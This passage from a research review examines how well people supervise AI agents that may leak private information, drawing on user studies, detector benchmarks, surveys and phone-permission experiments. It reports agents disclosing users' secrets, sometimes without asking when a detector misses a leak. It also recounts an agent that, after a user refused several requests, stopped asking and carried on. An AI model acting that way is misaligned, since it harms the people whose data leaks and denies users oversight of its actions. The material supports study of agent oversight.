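Only the privacy-minded group supervised the agent as a designer would hope. Another fifth of participants rejected the leaking reply because it didn't sound like them. That protection is accidental, and it would disappear once an agent learned to imitate their style. The "impressed, harm seen later" group is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a consent point. These people could recognise the harm when someone pointed it out, and most had kept the information out of their own replies. Yet they accepted it in the agent's reply, where the leaked information was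 often the extra detail that made the reply seem useful.

The group sizes don't fit the reported totals. The 80 people who saw no harm can't have disclosed anything they considered harmful, and they count as zero under the study's definition. Of the 85 privacy-minded participants, 71 wrote a reply with no harmful disclosure and preferred it to the agent's. That leaves at most 149 people who could have ended up with a harmful disclosure, but Zhang, Guo and Li count 181. Even if all 149 had disclosed everything, the average would be 49.7%, below the reported 55.0%. The extra cases may be the 58 people who liked the agent's reply and saw no harm in it.

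A calculation from the groups instead still shows that the agent roughly doubled average harmful disclosure, from 15.7% to about 35%, or to about 29% if "both look good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's reply.

The study probably overestimates how well people supervise an agent, because participants had just written their own reply and could compare the agent's with it. A real user would see only the agent's reply. The study may also underestimate human supervision, because the secrets were invented and participants could not delete a sentence from the agent's reply and send the rest.

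### An agent that speaks for its user

Two of the same researchers helped run a larger experiment that used participants' real secrets and let some participants edit. The paper first appeared in October 2025 as *Autonomy Matters*. Its later version is Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*.

Each of the 450 participants first wrote down three things they wouldn't want certain people to know. Those who would join a work meeting named a difficulty at work, a weekday plan and something from their personal life to keep from colleagues. Those who would plan a family trip named a plan, a money problem and a social activity to keep from relatives. The software put their answers into a mock calendar and notes. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini then wrote five messages for them in a group chat with two simulated characters,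 Mary and Sam. The characters asked questions such as whether tomorrow would suit everyone for a workshop.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of autonomy:

- **Confirm everything:** the participant approved or edited each message before the agent sent it.
- **Confirm flagged messages:** the agent sent messages by itself, but stopped for approval when a second model, GPT-4o, detected something sensitive.
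- **Act alone:** the participant could only watch.

They also varied whether the agent had access to all of the participant's information, everything except the three secrets, or nothing. This made nine groups of 50 people.

With full access, the agent leaked at least one secret for every participant and 2.4 on average. It had instructions to use relevant information from the profile, but none to keep anything private. The leaks therefore resulted from the experiment's design, and how people reacted to them is more interesting.

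### Asking only when something looks private

Among people whose agent had full access, those who confirmed only flagged messages were 0.79 points less concerned about their privacy on a seven-point scale than those who confirmed everything, and their trust was 0.49 points higher. People whose agent acted alone did not differ significantly from those who confirmed everything. The two groups may still have felt differently, because the estimated difference in concern was 0.23 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way.

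People who confirmed only flagged messages also felt more in control, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, although they decided on fewer messages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, while a pause at a risky moment supports them when they need it. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute the improvement in concern and trust partly to this feeling of control. But participants reported all of these feelings in the same survey, so the analysis can't rule out that people felt more in control because they trusted the agent more.

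The benefit also appeared only with the agent that leaked. When the agent knew everything except the secrets, people were almost equally concerned whether they confirmed every message or only flagged ones. When it knew nothing about them, concern was about one point higher, as estimated from the study's model, among those who confirmed only flagged messages.

One explanation for that last result is that these participants may have found their agent's silence unsettling. It had no secrets to leak and the detector raised no false alarms, so the agent never stopped to ask and in practice was the same as one that acts alone. If an agent is supposed to ask about private matters and never does, its user can't tell whether nothing private came up or the agent failed to recognise it. A short note at the end, such as "I sent five messages and found nothing private in them", might reassure the user,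 though it would be only as reliable as the detector.

### Who noticed the leaks

After the chat, participants said whether the agent's messages had contained any sensitive information. Based on their own lists, the correct answer was yes for all 150 people whose agent had full access, but 56 of them (37%) said no.

| Level of autonomy | Said that something sensitive appeared | Also removed something | Leaking messages the detector missed |
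|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 31 of 50 | 30 | 16 |
| Confirm flagged messages | 34 of 50 | 28 | 24 |
| Act alone | 29 of 50 | could not edit | 21 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking selectively helps people identify leaks, since 68% of those asked selectively noticed them compared with 62% of those who confirmed everything, a difference of three people. But their own analysis shows no significant effect on noticing, with a confidence interval from 13 percentage points worse to 24 points better. Slightly fewer people removed something when asked selectively, 28 compared with 30, and that difference is just as likely to be chance.

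People who noticed a leak usually acted on it. Of the 65 who noticed one and had an edit button, 58 (89%) removed at least one private item. They may not have removed every private item, though, since the agent leaked more than two for the average participant.

The 37% is surprising because the chat used the same warnings about sensitive content at all three levels of autonomy. Every participant who confirmed flagged messages had received at least one correct warning, in which the agent stopped and showed them a message containing one of their own secrets. Sixteen of these 50 participants still said afterwards that nothing sensitive had appeared. Some may have approved without reading. Others may have read the message and decided that the item was harmless in that conversation, or removed it and then answered about what was left. The yes-or-no question can't distinguish these explanations,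 so 32% (16 of 50) is probably an upper estimate of inattention in this group.

These participants could at least read the whole message. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, ChatGPT Actions and an agent called Manus by default give no context when they ask whether to allow an action.

### When the detector fails

An agent that asks only about flagged messages sends the others without asking, so the user depends on the detector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced 14 people for whom the detector had failed in one of two ways, to make sure that participants experienced what the study was about. Eleven had leaks but never received a correct warning. The other three received a warning although none of their messages contained anything sensitive. The reported benefits therefore apply to people for whom the detector worked at least once.

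Among the participants who remained, GPT-4o still missed 61 of the 377 messages that leaked a secret, according to two researchers who later checked all 2,250 messages by hand. Under selective confirmation with full access, the missed leaks affected 21 of the 50 participants. The agent sent at least one secret from each of these people to Mary and Sam without asking, despite telling them in effect that it would ask. People who confirmed everything could still have caught a leak that GPT-4o missed.

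The later version of the paper repeats the main analysis without anyone who experienced a detector error, which leaves 390 people. The benefits of selective confirmation are larger in this group. Concern falls by 1.12 points instead of 0.79, trust rises by 0.72 instead of 0.49, and people are more willing to use the agent. This fits the idea that selective confirmation is pleasant when the detector works. But excluding people leaves only about 30 at each level of autonomy with full access, and those excluded may have had secrets that were less obvious.

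Newer models miss fewer leaks, at the price of more false alarms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran several on the same messages.

| Detector | Leaks missed (of 377) | False alarms (of 1,873 harmless messages) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, used in the experiment | 61 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 106 |

GPT-5.5 would have stopped the chat at about one in every 18 harmless messages, which seems acceptable given that it would have missed almost nothing. DeepSeek V4 Flash is small enough that it might run on the user's own computer, in which case she wouldn't have to send her secrets to another company to protect them.

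A better detector helps less if people approve the leaks it flags. Suppose users let 37% of the flagged leaks pass. With GPT-4o, about 178 of the 377 leaks would get out, because the detector would miss 61 and users would approve 117. With GPT-5.5, 144 would still get out, nearly all with the user's approval. This is the fallible reviewer problem from the decision theory, and the detector can't solve it.

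The detector also had a fairly easy task. The survey suggested examples such as debts and medical appointments, which almost anyone would treat as private. In the earlier study by Zhang, Guo and Li, 64 of the 300 participants objected to details the researchers had not labelled sensitive. A detector that relies on common ideas of privacy will miss more of these personal exceptions, such as the restaurant where someone's former partner works.

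### Keeping private data away from the agent

Participants had the least to supervise when the agent knew everything except their secrets, and they did better than any group whose agent had full access. When they also confirmed every message, their concern was 1.39 points lower than with full access and their trust was 0.88 points higher. Across the three levels of autonomy, 89% found the agent without their secrets useful, compared with 81% for the agent with full access. An agent can't leak secrets it hasn't read, so people don't need to catch those leaks.

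But this was an ideal case, because participants had typed out their secrets minutes before. Most people have no such list and would struggle to write one that covered every future conversation. The agent also never needed a secret to do its job. In ordinary use, it might need the user's bank balance to plan a trip or the details of a medical appointment to arrange a meeting.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PrivWeb*, automate part of this work (this is a different Zhang). PrivWeb is an add-on for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent reads a page, a language model on the user's computer searches it for 13 kinds of personal information and hides what it finds from the agent. What happens next depends on the kind:

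- **Financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses:** the agent stops until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny".
- **Everything else, including names, addresses, phone numbers and health information:** the agent continues without the information, and the user can release it in a side panel.

The default provides most of the protection here. If the user ignores the side panel, her health information stays hidden, whereas an inattentive user in the group chat let her secrets be shared. The usual mistake is therefore withholding data that should have been shared, which the user will often discover because the task stalls. The tiers are crude, though, because they depend only on the type of data. An email address causes the same interruption whether a shop needs it to confirm an order or a site has no reason to have it.

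PrivWeb can also hide only what it detects. On 2,189 pieces of personal information from real browsing sessions, the local model's average accuracy was 75.4%. It was 100% for health and financial information, but there were only 28 examples. For online identities, the most common kind, it was 71.1%, and for identity numbers 72.5%. PrivWeb is supposed to stop and ask the user about both of these kinds, but if the model doesn't recognise an identity number, the agent reads it and the user gets no prompt.

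The search takes time too, averaging 6.42 seconds per page. Tasks in the technical test took 19 steps on average, so if every step opened a page that needed a new search, PrivWeb would add about two minutes to each task. Using a smaller model cut the search to 4.05 seconds, but accuracy fell to 58.9%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say users of the full system didn't mind the wait. They also acknowledge that withholding information sometimes made tasks less efficient.

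Fourteen people, with an average age of 23, tried PrivWeb on everyday tasks such as tracking an order or booking a medical appointment. They compared it with a version that highlighted private information but gave them no control over it, and with one that did neither. Highlighting without control was frustrating, and one participant said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." Thirteen of the 14 preferred the full system, and participants rated it better than both alternatives at protecting personal information.

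Participants could also correct the system by clicking on anything it had missed, but they seldom did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest either that the existing controls were enough, or that watching the page was too much work and people assumed the agent needed whatever it was reading. The group-chat experiment makes the second explanation seem more likely. People felt better protected, but the study can't show how much better protected they were because it didn't compare what the agent learned under each version with what the user wanted it to learn.

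A user can also state a limit in her own words and have separate software enforce it. In the study in *Options, Not Clicks*, participants typed rules such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is a US wage statement), and a system called Conleash applied them while a real agent worked. When Conleash and a language model differed on whether an action was safe, all 16 participants agreed with Conleash's judgment. With such a rule, the user doesn't need to be watching when the agent sends something, but the rule protects only what she thought of beforehand.

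### Feeling in control and catching errors

In the group chat, people's feelings were a poor guide to how well they were protected. With full access, those who confirmed everything and those who could only watch reported similar concern and trust. Yet 30 of the 50 people who confirmed everything noticed a leak and removed something private, which those who could only watch had no way to do. Selective confirmation made people feel more in control but did not clearly help them catch more. A company that chose a design from satisfaction scores alone would see little reason to have people confirm everything rather than nothing.

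*PrivWeb* compared three versions of its tool, only one of which let users control anything. Users said that the tool protected them better, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the versions. The result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06), and with 14 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it is a reason not to treat how much control people feel they have as a measure of how much they actually have.

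Confidence is no better a guide, judging by an experiment outside privacy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence in the second half was no more accurate.

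The time people spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time the repair took. Programming experience helped, but experience with AI agents did not, so Ruth may not get better at supervising her agent just by using it.

Privacy leaks resemble these hidden mistakes because the agent usually still completes its task. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a pilot test in which an agent called OpenClaw completed its task in 67 of the 87 cases where it violated privacy. In one case, it wrote to a dismissed employee about severance, as asked, but also mentioned a secret investigation into that person. Someone who checks only whether the email is polite and answers the question will miss the leak. To find it, they have to consider what the recipient already knows.

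A warning can prompt that kind of reading, but people may then check only what it flags. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study, eight participants showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information when they used an ordinary chatbot. When a panel flagged such information before they sent it, most hid at least some of the flagged items, but they made little effort to protect sensitive details it had not flagged. If the same happens with agents, a detector that misses a secret could leave its user less protected than she thinks, because she may assume that anything not flagged is safe to share.

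*Disclose with Care* (2026) let people who had just talked to an interview chatbot remove personal details from the transcript. Some edited it freely, and others received suggestions from an AI. Both groups felt similarly comfortable, but those who received suggestions left far fewer personal details in their transcripts. Accepting a suggested cut takes less effort than finding the sentence to cut. In John's case, the assistant could have shown him the email with the line about other companies already removed and offered to put it back.

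People also pay closer attention after a failure, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when there had been one correct task since the failure. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds for privacy, a single lesson about leaks when someone installs an agent won't help her much a month later.

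Future experiments should therefore record which private items reach the recipient, and ask people separately how they feel. They should also include harmless messages among the leaks, because a screen that made people reject everything would catch every leak but be useless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sets up such a test for agent approvals in general, assigning 80 volunteers to four different approval screens and examining their decisions on unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of the screens contain identical facts, but one lists the agent's past actions by time and the other links them to what the next action would cause. In John's case, the first would show that the assistant opened his calendar at 10:02, and the second would show that his manager is about to learn about the recruiter.

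## Surveys and interviews about what people would delegate

In the supervision experiments, people judged messages that an agent had written. People might also judge the same message differently depending on whether a person or an agent sends it. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked some people about messages that a person would send, and others about the same messages that the person's AI assistant would send automatically.

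### The same message from a person and from an agent

Each of the 169 participants, all in the United States, took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, and kept it throughout. Each judged about ten of the 60 scenarios, all of which involved sharing something people would normally keep private. Every scenario had nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend how a survivor of domestic violence is doing. The least revealing version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version uses the name Emily and includes her morning jogs, her first therapy session and the place where she attended a meeting.

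Having an agent as the sender did not significantly change how willing people were to accept the messages overall, and it didn't make them warier of detail. It made them warier of names and other identifying information. An exploratory analysis found these significant changes:

| Who judged the message | Whom it was about | Version | Change when an agent sent it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
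| sender | the sender | named, general or moderately detailed | −24 |
| recipient | the sender | named, any level of detail | −28 to −30 |
| recipient | someone else | named, any level of detail | −13 to −15 |
| recipient | someone else | anonymous, moderately or very detailed | +14 to +16 |

When people imagined a message about themselves, including their name made a significant difference only if the agent was going to send it, not if they would send it by hand. People who were the subject of someone else's message, who had the most to lose, showed no significant change for any version.

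Each participant judged either human senders or AI senders, so the study compares groups and can't show that the same person would accept less from an agent. For senders writing about themselves, each group had only about 30 people. The main statistical model accounts for differences in how willing people are to share, but not in how much names bother them, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

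Part of the effect may come from people disliking software that introduces itself as them, even if they would be happy to give their names. In one scenario, the named version of a message about the sender opens with "Jane here", while the anonymous version talks about people the sender knows. But this can't explain why names also mattered more in messages about other people, where the effect was roughly half as large.

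### Learning from choices people made for themselves

An agent that learns from Ruth's sent mail learns what she is willing to say herself. Suppose she would accept 96% of a certain kind of message that names her if she sent it, but 24 points fewer, or 72%, if her agent sent it. An agent that relied on the 96% would send these messages without asking. With the penalties from the restaurant example, its average loss would be 2.8 per message, compared with 0.5 for asking. The gap may be much smaller for ordinary messages, since Guo and colleagues used awkward ones. But if the gap exists, it makes the agent too confident that it may share, and learning from more of Ruth's old mail won't correct the error.

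The tests of ARIEL have this weakness, whereas Wu and colleagues asked people directly what an assistant could share.

The results also suggest that, if people object to the name more than to the detail, an agent can often share the detail and leave out the name instead of refusing. Ruth's agent could tell her team that she is away because of an illness in the family, and ask her before adding that the patient is her sister. This wouldn't have helped John, because his manager knew whose email she was reading.

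A person's choices in one scenario were also a weak guide to their choices in another, only slightly better than a stranger's choices in that second scenario. The same person's answers in two scenarios agreed on 64% of the versions of a message, on average. Two people who judged the same scenario, in the same role and with the same kind of sender, agreed on 59%. In 72% of cases, people accepted some versions of a message and rejected others, which a log of "allow" and "deny" can't capture.

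Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent shouldn't decide what to disclose based only on a profile, past sharing or passive observation. They want designers to ask people again when the agent takes on a different part of the work. They also argue that the user shouldn't have the only say when a message concerns someone else, but they leave open how an agent should settle a disagreement between the two.

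### Control, until the requests pile up

People had mixed feelings about autonomous privacy assistants well before language-model agents. *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant* (Colnago et al., 2020) reports interviews with 17 people about assistants that would notify them, recommend an answer or decide for them when nearby connected devices collected their data. Participants weighed their wish for control against their fear of being overwhelmed.

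Marky and colleagues presented the same three options to 1,126 people. Participants first ranked the options in general, without knowing how often the assistant would need an answer.

| Assistant | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| notifies | 35% | 30% |
| recommends | 41% | 13% |
| decides | 23% | 58% |

People who disliked the assistant that makes decisions for them mostly said they wanted to make conscious decisions themselves. Others didn't trust AI, or didn't want the assistant to collect data about them.

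The same people then ranked the assistants in 18 situations. These varied in whether the devices were in their own home or someone else's, what data the devices requested, and whether there were 5, 25 or 100 requests a day. At 5 requests, the three assistants came first about equally often. The assistant that decides got 49% of first choices at 25 requests and 61% at 100, so most people who had wanted control in principle apparently preferred to give it up when there were 100 requests a day.

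This gives some reason to doubt that all the "ask me next time" answers in Wu and colleagues' study would stay the same with regular use, since nobody told those participants how often the assistant would ask. But Marky and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that participants "exclusively preferred" full autonomy once requests became frequent. Full autonomy was the most popular choice within each type of user, but even at 100 requests a day, almost four in ten first choices went to an assistant that leaves the decision to the user. Each participant also saw all 18 situations, so the changing number of requests was hard to miss, and nobody had to answer any of the requests.

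More requests also made people less willing to share. They would have allowed 46% of data collection at 5 requests a day and 37% at 100. So an agent that takes over because there are too many requests shouldn't assume its user has stopped caring about the data. An agent that mostly refuses would fit these answers better. One participant would have liked the notifying assistant more if it automatically denied requests the participant ignored.

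Location also mattered. In other people's homes, participants preferred a recommendation to an automatic decision, and they would have allowed less data collection there (36%) than at home (47%). This seems to conflict with Marky and colleagues' advice that users should get the most control in their own homes. People may want more help with a friend's smart speaker because they know less about it, but they also seem most reluctant to let software decide there.

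### Which tasks people would hand over

Privacy decisions usually come up during other tasks, so people may delegate them without thinking of them as privacy decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area.

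Across all areas, 41% of answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount", and 34% were "none" or "a little". People were most reluctant about mental health, where 32% wanted no automation. They were most willing to hand over communication completely, with 25% choosing "the entire amount". This is a little alarming, since John's assistant revealed his job search through communication, and the agents in the supervision experiments leaked people's secrets the same way. A person who delegates her email is probably thinking about the time she'll save rather than the dozens of small disclosures in her replies.

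Concern about privacy did not predict how much people wanted to automate once the analysis controlled for other factors, including trust in the agent, which was the strongest predictor. Concern may still matter, because if worrying about their data makes people trust an agent less, that effect would show up as an effect of trust. Privacy concern was highest for mental health and personal finance. People wanted the least automation for mental health but a moderate amount for personal finance.

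Software practitioners, who already give agents access to their computers, set stricter limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 of them and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. This needn't conflict with the enthusiasm for delegating communication, since an email assistant needs access to someone's inbox and a coding agent doesn't. Contextual integrity would predict different answers for the two.

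Nearly all the practitioners (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. That makes sense for code, because an agent that can only read files can't damage them, but it is a poor rule for personal data, where leaks often begin with reading, as with John's calendar.

### Cleaning up afterwards

People seem more willing to let agents act alone on data that has already been disclosed. Xu and Li interviewed 12 people who worried about how different apps handled their data. One looked through an app for the study and found all her previous addresses, including some she had forgotten. The researchers then drew up nine ideas for privacy agents and showed them as comic strips to 116 people, each of whom rated and ranked three.

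The top-ranked agent finds what someone's public accounts reveal about them and suggests how to make them harder to identify. Of the 37 people who saw it, 21 ranked it first. The next two were an agent that updates old posts when its user's preferences change and one that deletes its user's input history at intervals the user sets. All three deal with data after the user has shared it. The top-ranked agent asks the user to confirm key decisions, while the other two work unsupervised.

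Xu and Li read this as a challenge to the assumption that users demand control. The ranking can't really support that reading, because the nine agents did different jobs, and people may have voted for getting rid of old posts rather than for autonomy. Two other agents that ask for confirmation came last, behind three that leave every action to the user, so the ranking doesn't simply run from more autonomy to less. Every comic strip also ended with the problem solved, so participants who praised the agents' accuracy had not seen one make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong photograph.

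Still, there is a good reason to accept more autonomy for this kind of work. An agent that hides an old post by mistake may annoy its user, but it doesn't reveal anything new to anyone. An agent that decides who sees new posts came fourth, so people didn't reject it, but one participant thought it gave the app "too much power" and worried about what would happen if someone compromised it.

### What they ask designers for

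Several wishes come up again and again, although some of them come more from researchers than from the people they studied.

| Wish | From participants | From researchers |
|---|---|---|
| adjustable autonomy | 56% of practitioners wanted finer control over permissions or resources | Marky and colleagues: a "remember me" option, and a say in when the assistant starts deciding |
| confirmation when it matters | 9% of open answers about everyday tasks asked to keep approval, review or a final say | Xu and Li: light confirmation steps for sensitive decisions |
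| reversibility | 69% of practitioners were less willing to let an agent delete files | *Let the Agent Do It?*: prompts that show whether the user can undo the action, and how |
| a usable record | 58% of practitioners wanted lasting information or audit logs | Xu and Li: logs of what data the agent accessed and why |

The 9% is lower than one might expect from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, which presents "bounded autonomy" as a recurring preference, in which the agent does most of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But the question was open-ended and only about how the AI should do the task, so many people who would insist on approving an appointment may not have thought to say so. A direct question would probably have produced a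 much higher figure, perhaps too high, since approval sounds attractive when people don't have to spend any time giving it.

Sharing personal data is usually harder to undo than editing code. Practitioners can let an agent edit files because they keep backups and earlier versions, but a user can't make a manager forget what an agent has disclosed. A privacy agent could at least tell users which decisions they can undo, so they know which ones most need their attention.

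People want a record of what an agent did, but 42% of the practitioners surveyed said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 63% doubted that agents always do what they claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends making the important parts easier to find rather than showing more. For Ruth, that might mean a short list of who received what, with anything unusual at the top, instead of a transcript of every step.

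People also want to say no to more than a single action. When one practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests letting users reject either one action or a whole way of doing the task. John could then tell his assistant not to use any information about his job search, whatever the source, instead of blocking access to his calendar and hoping the assistant wouldn't look in his inbox.

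The hardest wishes to reconcile are for control and for few interruptions. One practitioner wanted agents confined to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. Setting such limits beforehand is one way to give users control without more prompts, provided the software enforces them. The agent would still need to ask some questions later, but it could ask fewer.

People also have conflicting wishes about how much an agent should know about them. They like recommendations based on their earlier choices, but some with strong privacy concerns reject such an assistant because it has to collect those choices. Participants in the study by Xu and Li wanted one agent for all their accounts but worried that a hacker could then find everything in one place. Keeping the data on the user's device reduces this risk, but an agent that can act in all the user's accounts is still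 a tempting target for hackers.

### Why wishes may not predict use

Most of these participants were imagining agents they had never used. They could picture the convenience or the loss of control, but they had not experienced a wrong disclosure or a month of approval prompts. They could have overestimated or underestimated how much control they would want. Someone who asks to approve everything may give up after a few days, and someone who wants to delegate everything may change her mind after the agent sends an embarrassing email.

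The practitioners had used agents, but they were reporting their own behaviour, and their answers were not entirely consistent. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and another third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said "I'm not going to read anything". The survey doesn't show how many of those who say they read carefully would also stop reading under a deadline. Records of real use are better evidence for that.

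A person's wish can still deserve respect if they don't act on it. For example, if Ruth wants to decide who gets her location but taps "allow" when she is late for a train, she has a reason to ask for an agent that protects her choices when she is in a hurry.

The samples also leave out people whose views might matter. Marky and colleagues' participants had an average age of 27, and more than a third were students. In the survey on everyday tasks, 62% of participants had a positive view of AI, and only people who had used it could take part. The practitioners volunteered without pay, many through professional contacts or online forums, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than their colleagues. People who refuse to use AI agents are mostly missing, although other people's agents will handle their data too.

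### Whether one default could suit everyone

People differ in what they would delegate, but not in ways that make it easy to choose a setting for them. Marky and colleagues sorted participants by how much they knew about privacy and how motivated they were to protect it. When requests were rare, knowledgeable and motivated people preferred to be notified and decide for themselves, while people low on both usually preferred the assistant to decide. Guo and colleagues found that people with a high need for privacy accepted 15% of messages that fully identified someone else, compared with 25% for those with a low need. The two groups hardly differed on anonymous messages. Neither age nor general attitude to AI had a significant effect.

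Sorting users into profiles at set-up is also unreliable. In a pilot test of the questionnaire that Marky and colleagues used to assign profiles, 60 of 200 people rated their assigned profile three or lower out of five. An agent that relied on this questionnaire would start with a poorly matched profile for a fair number of its users.

If every user had to have the same level of autonomy, recommending would be the best choice, because only 13% ranked it last. But it would become a nuisance at 100 requests a day, and the assistant would be most annoying to people who find themselves surrounded by devices they didn't choose. A default that depends on the request should suit more people than any fixed level:

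- **The first request of a kind:** the agent recommends an answer and offers to remember the user's choice.
- **No answer:** the agent treats silence as a refusal.
- **Too many requests:** above a daily number that the user sets, the agent refuses the rest and lists them for later.
- **Messages that identify someone:** the agent leaves the name out if the message works without it, and otherwise asks before sending.

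None of the surveys tested this combination. People who don't want an agent to remember their choices would need a version that only notifies them and keeps no profile. The least concerned users would probably find the default too strict, and some would miss things they wanted, such as Ruth's flood warnings. But they could loosen it once they noticed, whereas someone who starts with a lenient default may not realize she wanted a stricter one until the agent has disclosed something.

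## Evidence from real use

Researchers need a record of daily use to see whether Ruth checks her agent's decisions, because a survey can only show whether she thinks she would. Some of the most detailed records come from studies of phone permissions published between 2016 and 2018. The software in these studies was much simpler than today's agents, but it recommended or made privacy decisions for people in their everyday lives, and researchers logged how often those people stepped in.

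### Recommendations people could refuse

*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested a permission assistant on participants' own Android phones. The assistant asked each participant three to five questions and matched them with a group of people who had similar preferences. It then recommended switching off some of the permissions that apps already had, and never recommended granting any. Participants could read an explanation and then accept or reject the recommendations, one at a time or all together.

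*Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021), the final report of a Carnegie Mellon University project, describes a study of 72 people, 49 of whom used a privacy assistant. The assistant made no recommendations to 22 of them because its model indicated that they were satisfied with their settings. The other 27 received 249 recommendations and accepted 196 (79%). Over the next six days, their phones prompted them daily to review their permissions, and they reversed 10 of the 196 changes they had accepted.

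Carter suspected inertia in this study. The daily reminders weaken that explanation, because participants engaged with them substantially and still left most of the accepted recommendations unchanged. But six days may be too short for someone to miss a permission that an app needs only occasionally.

Participants also turned down 53 of the 249 recommendations, about one in five, at the consent point. Rejecting a recommendation before it took effect was far more common than reversing it afterwards, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because people had already filtered out the recommendations they disliked. If the assistant had applied all 249 by itself, users would have had to find and undo those 53.

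The figures are weak evidence about an agent that grants access, because this assistant could err only by wrongly refusing a permission, which the user could switch back on. The participants were also unusual. They used "rooted" phones, on which the owner has removed the maker's restrictions, and a rival research group described them as privacy-conscious and fairly expert with technology.

### A phone that refused requests by itself

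That group objected that a fixed setting for each app ignores the circumstances of a request. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reported on 131 people whose phones logged apps' requests for sensitive data for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each person's phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. Participants said they would have blocked 60% of these requests.

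A model then predicted these answers from the person's earlier ones, the app on the screen, whether the requesting app was visible, and habits such as how the person locked the phone. It was right 96.8% of the time. Android's rule, which asks the first time an app requests a type of data and reuses that answer afterward, was right 84% of the time. But the prompts told participants that their answers would have no effect, so nobody had to use an app that had lost access to data.

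Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, removed that weakness. They gave people phones to use as their main phone for a week, and refusing a request on these phones actually blocked the data. To stop apps from crashing, the phone usually sent them harmless fake data instead. For example, an app that wasn't allowed to use the microphone received a recording of a whale song. The researchers handed out 62 phones but got usable data from 37 people. Most of the missing data was due to technical faults.

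Apps on these phones requested sensitive data about once every four seconds per person, so no one could have answered every request. The phone learned from 12 early answers and then decided by itself, unless its confidence was low. It refused about 10% of requests, or more than 2,000 per person per day.

| | Ask once and reuse the answer | Model on the phone | Model run later on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
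| Median accuracy | 80.0% | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| F1 score for "allow" | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| F1 score for "deny" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The model that ran on people's phones cut errors by half. It prompted most people 12 times, compared with a median of 15 prompts if the phone had asked on first use. The paper's headline figure, a 75% cut in errors, is for another model that never ran on anyone's phone.

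The model was still weakest on refusals, and most of its mistakes were sharing data that people wanted to withhold. A model would score 0.50 if it caught half of the requests that people wanted to refuse and half of its own refusals were unwanted. People denied 26% of the test requests, so a phone that allowed everything would have matched about 74% of their answers.

The phone also rarely flagged decisions that were likely to be wrong. Only four people saw a prompt caused by low confidence, and each saw just one. Wijesekera and colleagues count this as a benefit, because fewer prompts mean less habituation. But the model disagreed with the median participant on about one request in ten, so the confidence score missed most of its errors. A privacy agent with the same fault would rarely interrupt its users, even when it was sharing data they wanted to keep private.

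The study also found a problem with asking only once. For 64% of participants, a later answer about the same app and the same type of data contradicted the first. Eleven people hadn't known that their first answer would apply to all later requests, and one had expected it to cover "just that one use". If Ruth taps "allow" thinking it covers a single use, an agent that treats her tap as a lasting preference is wrong about what she wants, even if she paid full attention.

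### Checking the phone's decisions

The phones included a screen where users could review and change the model's decisions. Tsai, Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) had designed the screen in *Turtle Guard* and first tested it online, on a simulated phone. It showed which requests the phone had recently allowed or denied and offered three settings for each permission: always, only while the app is in use, and never. Android's settings at the time had only on and off.

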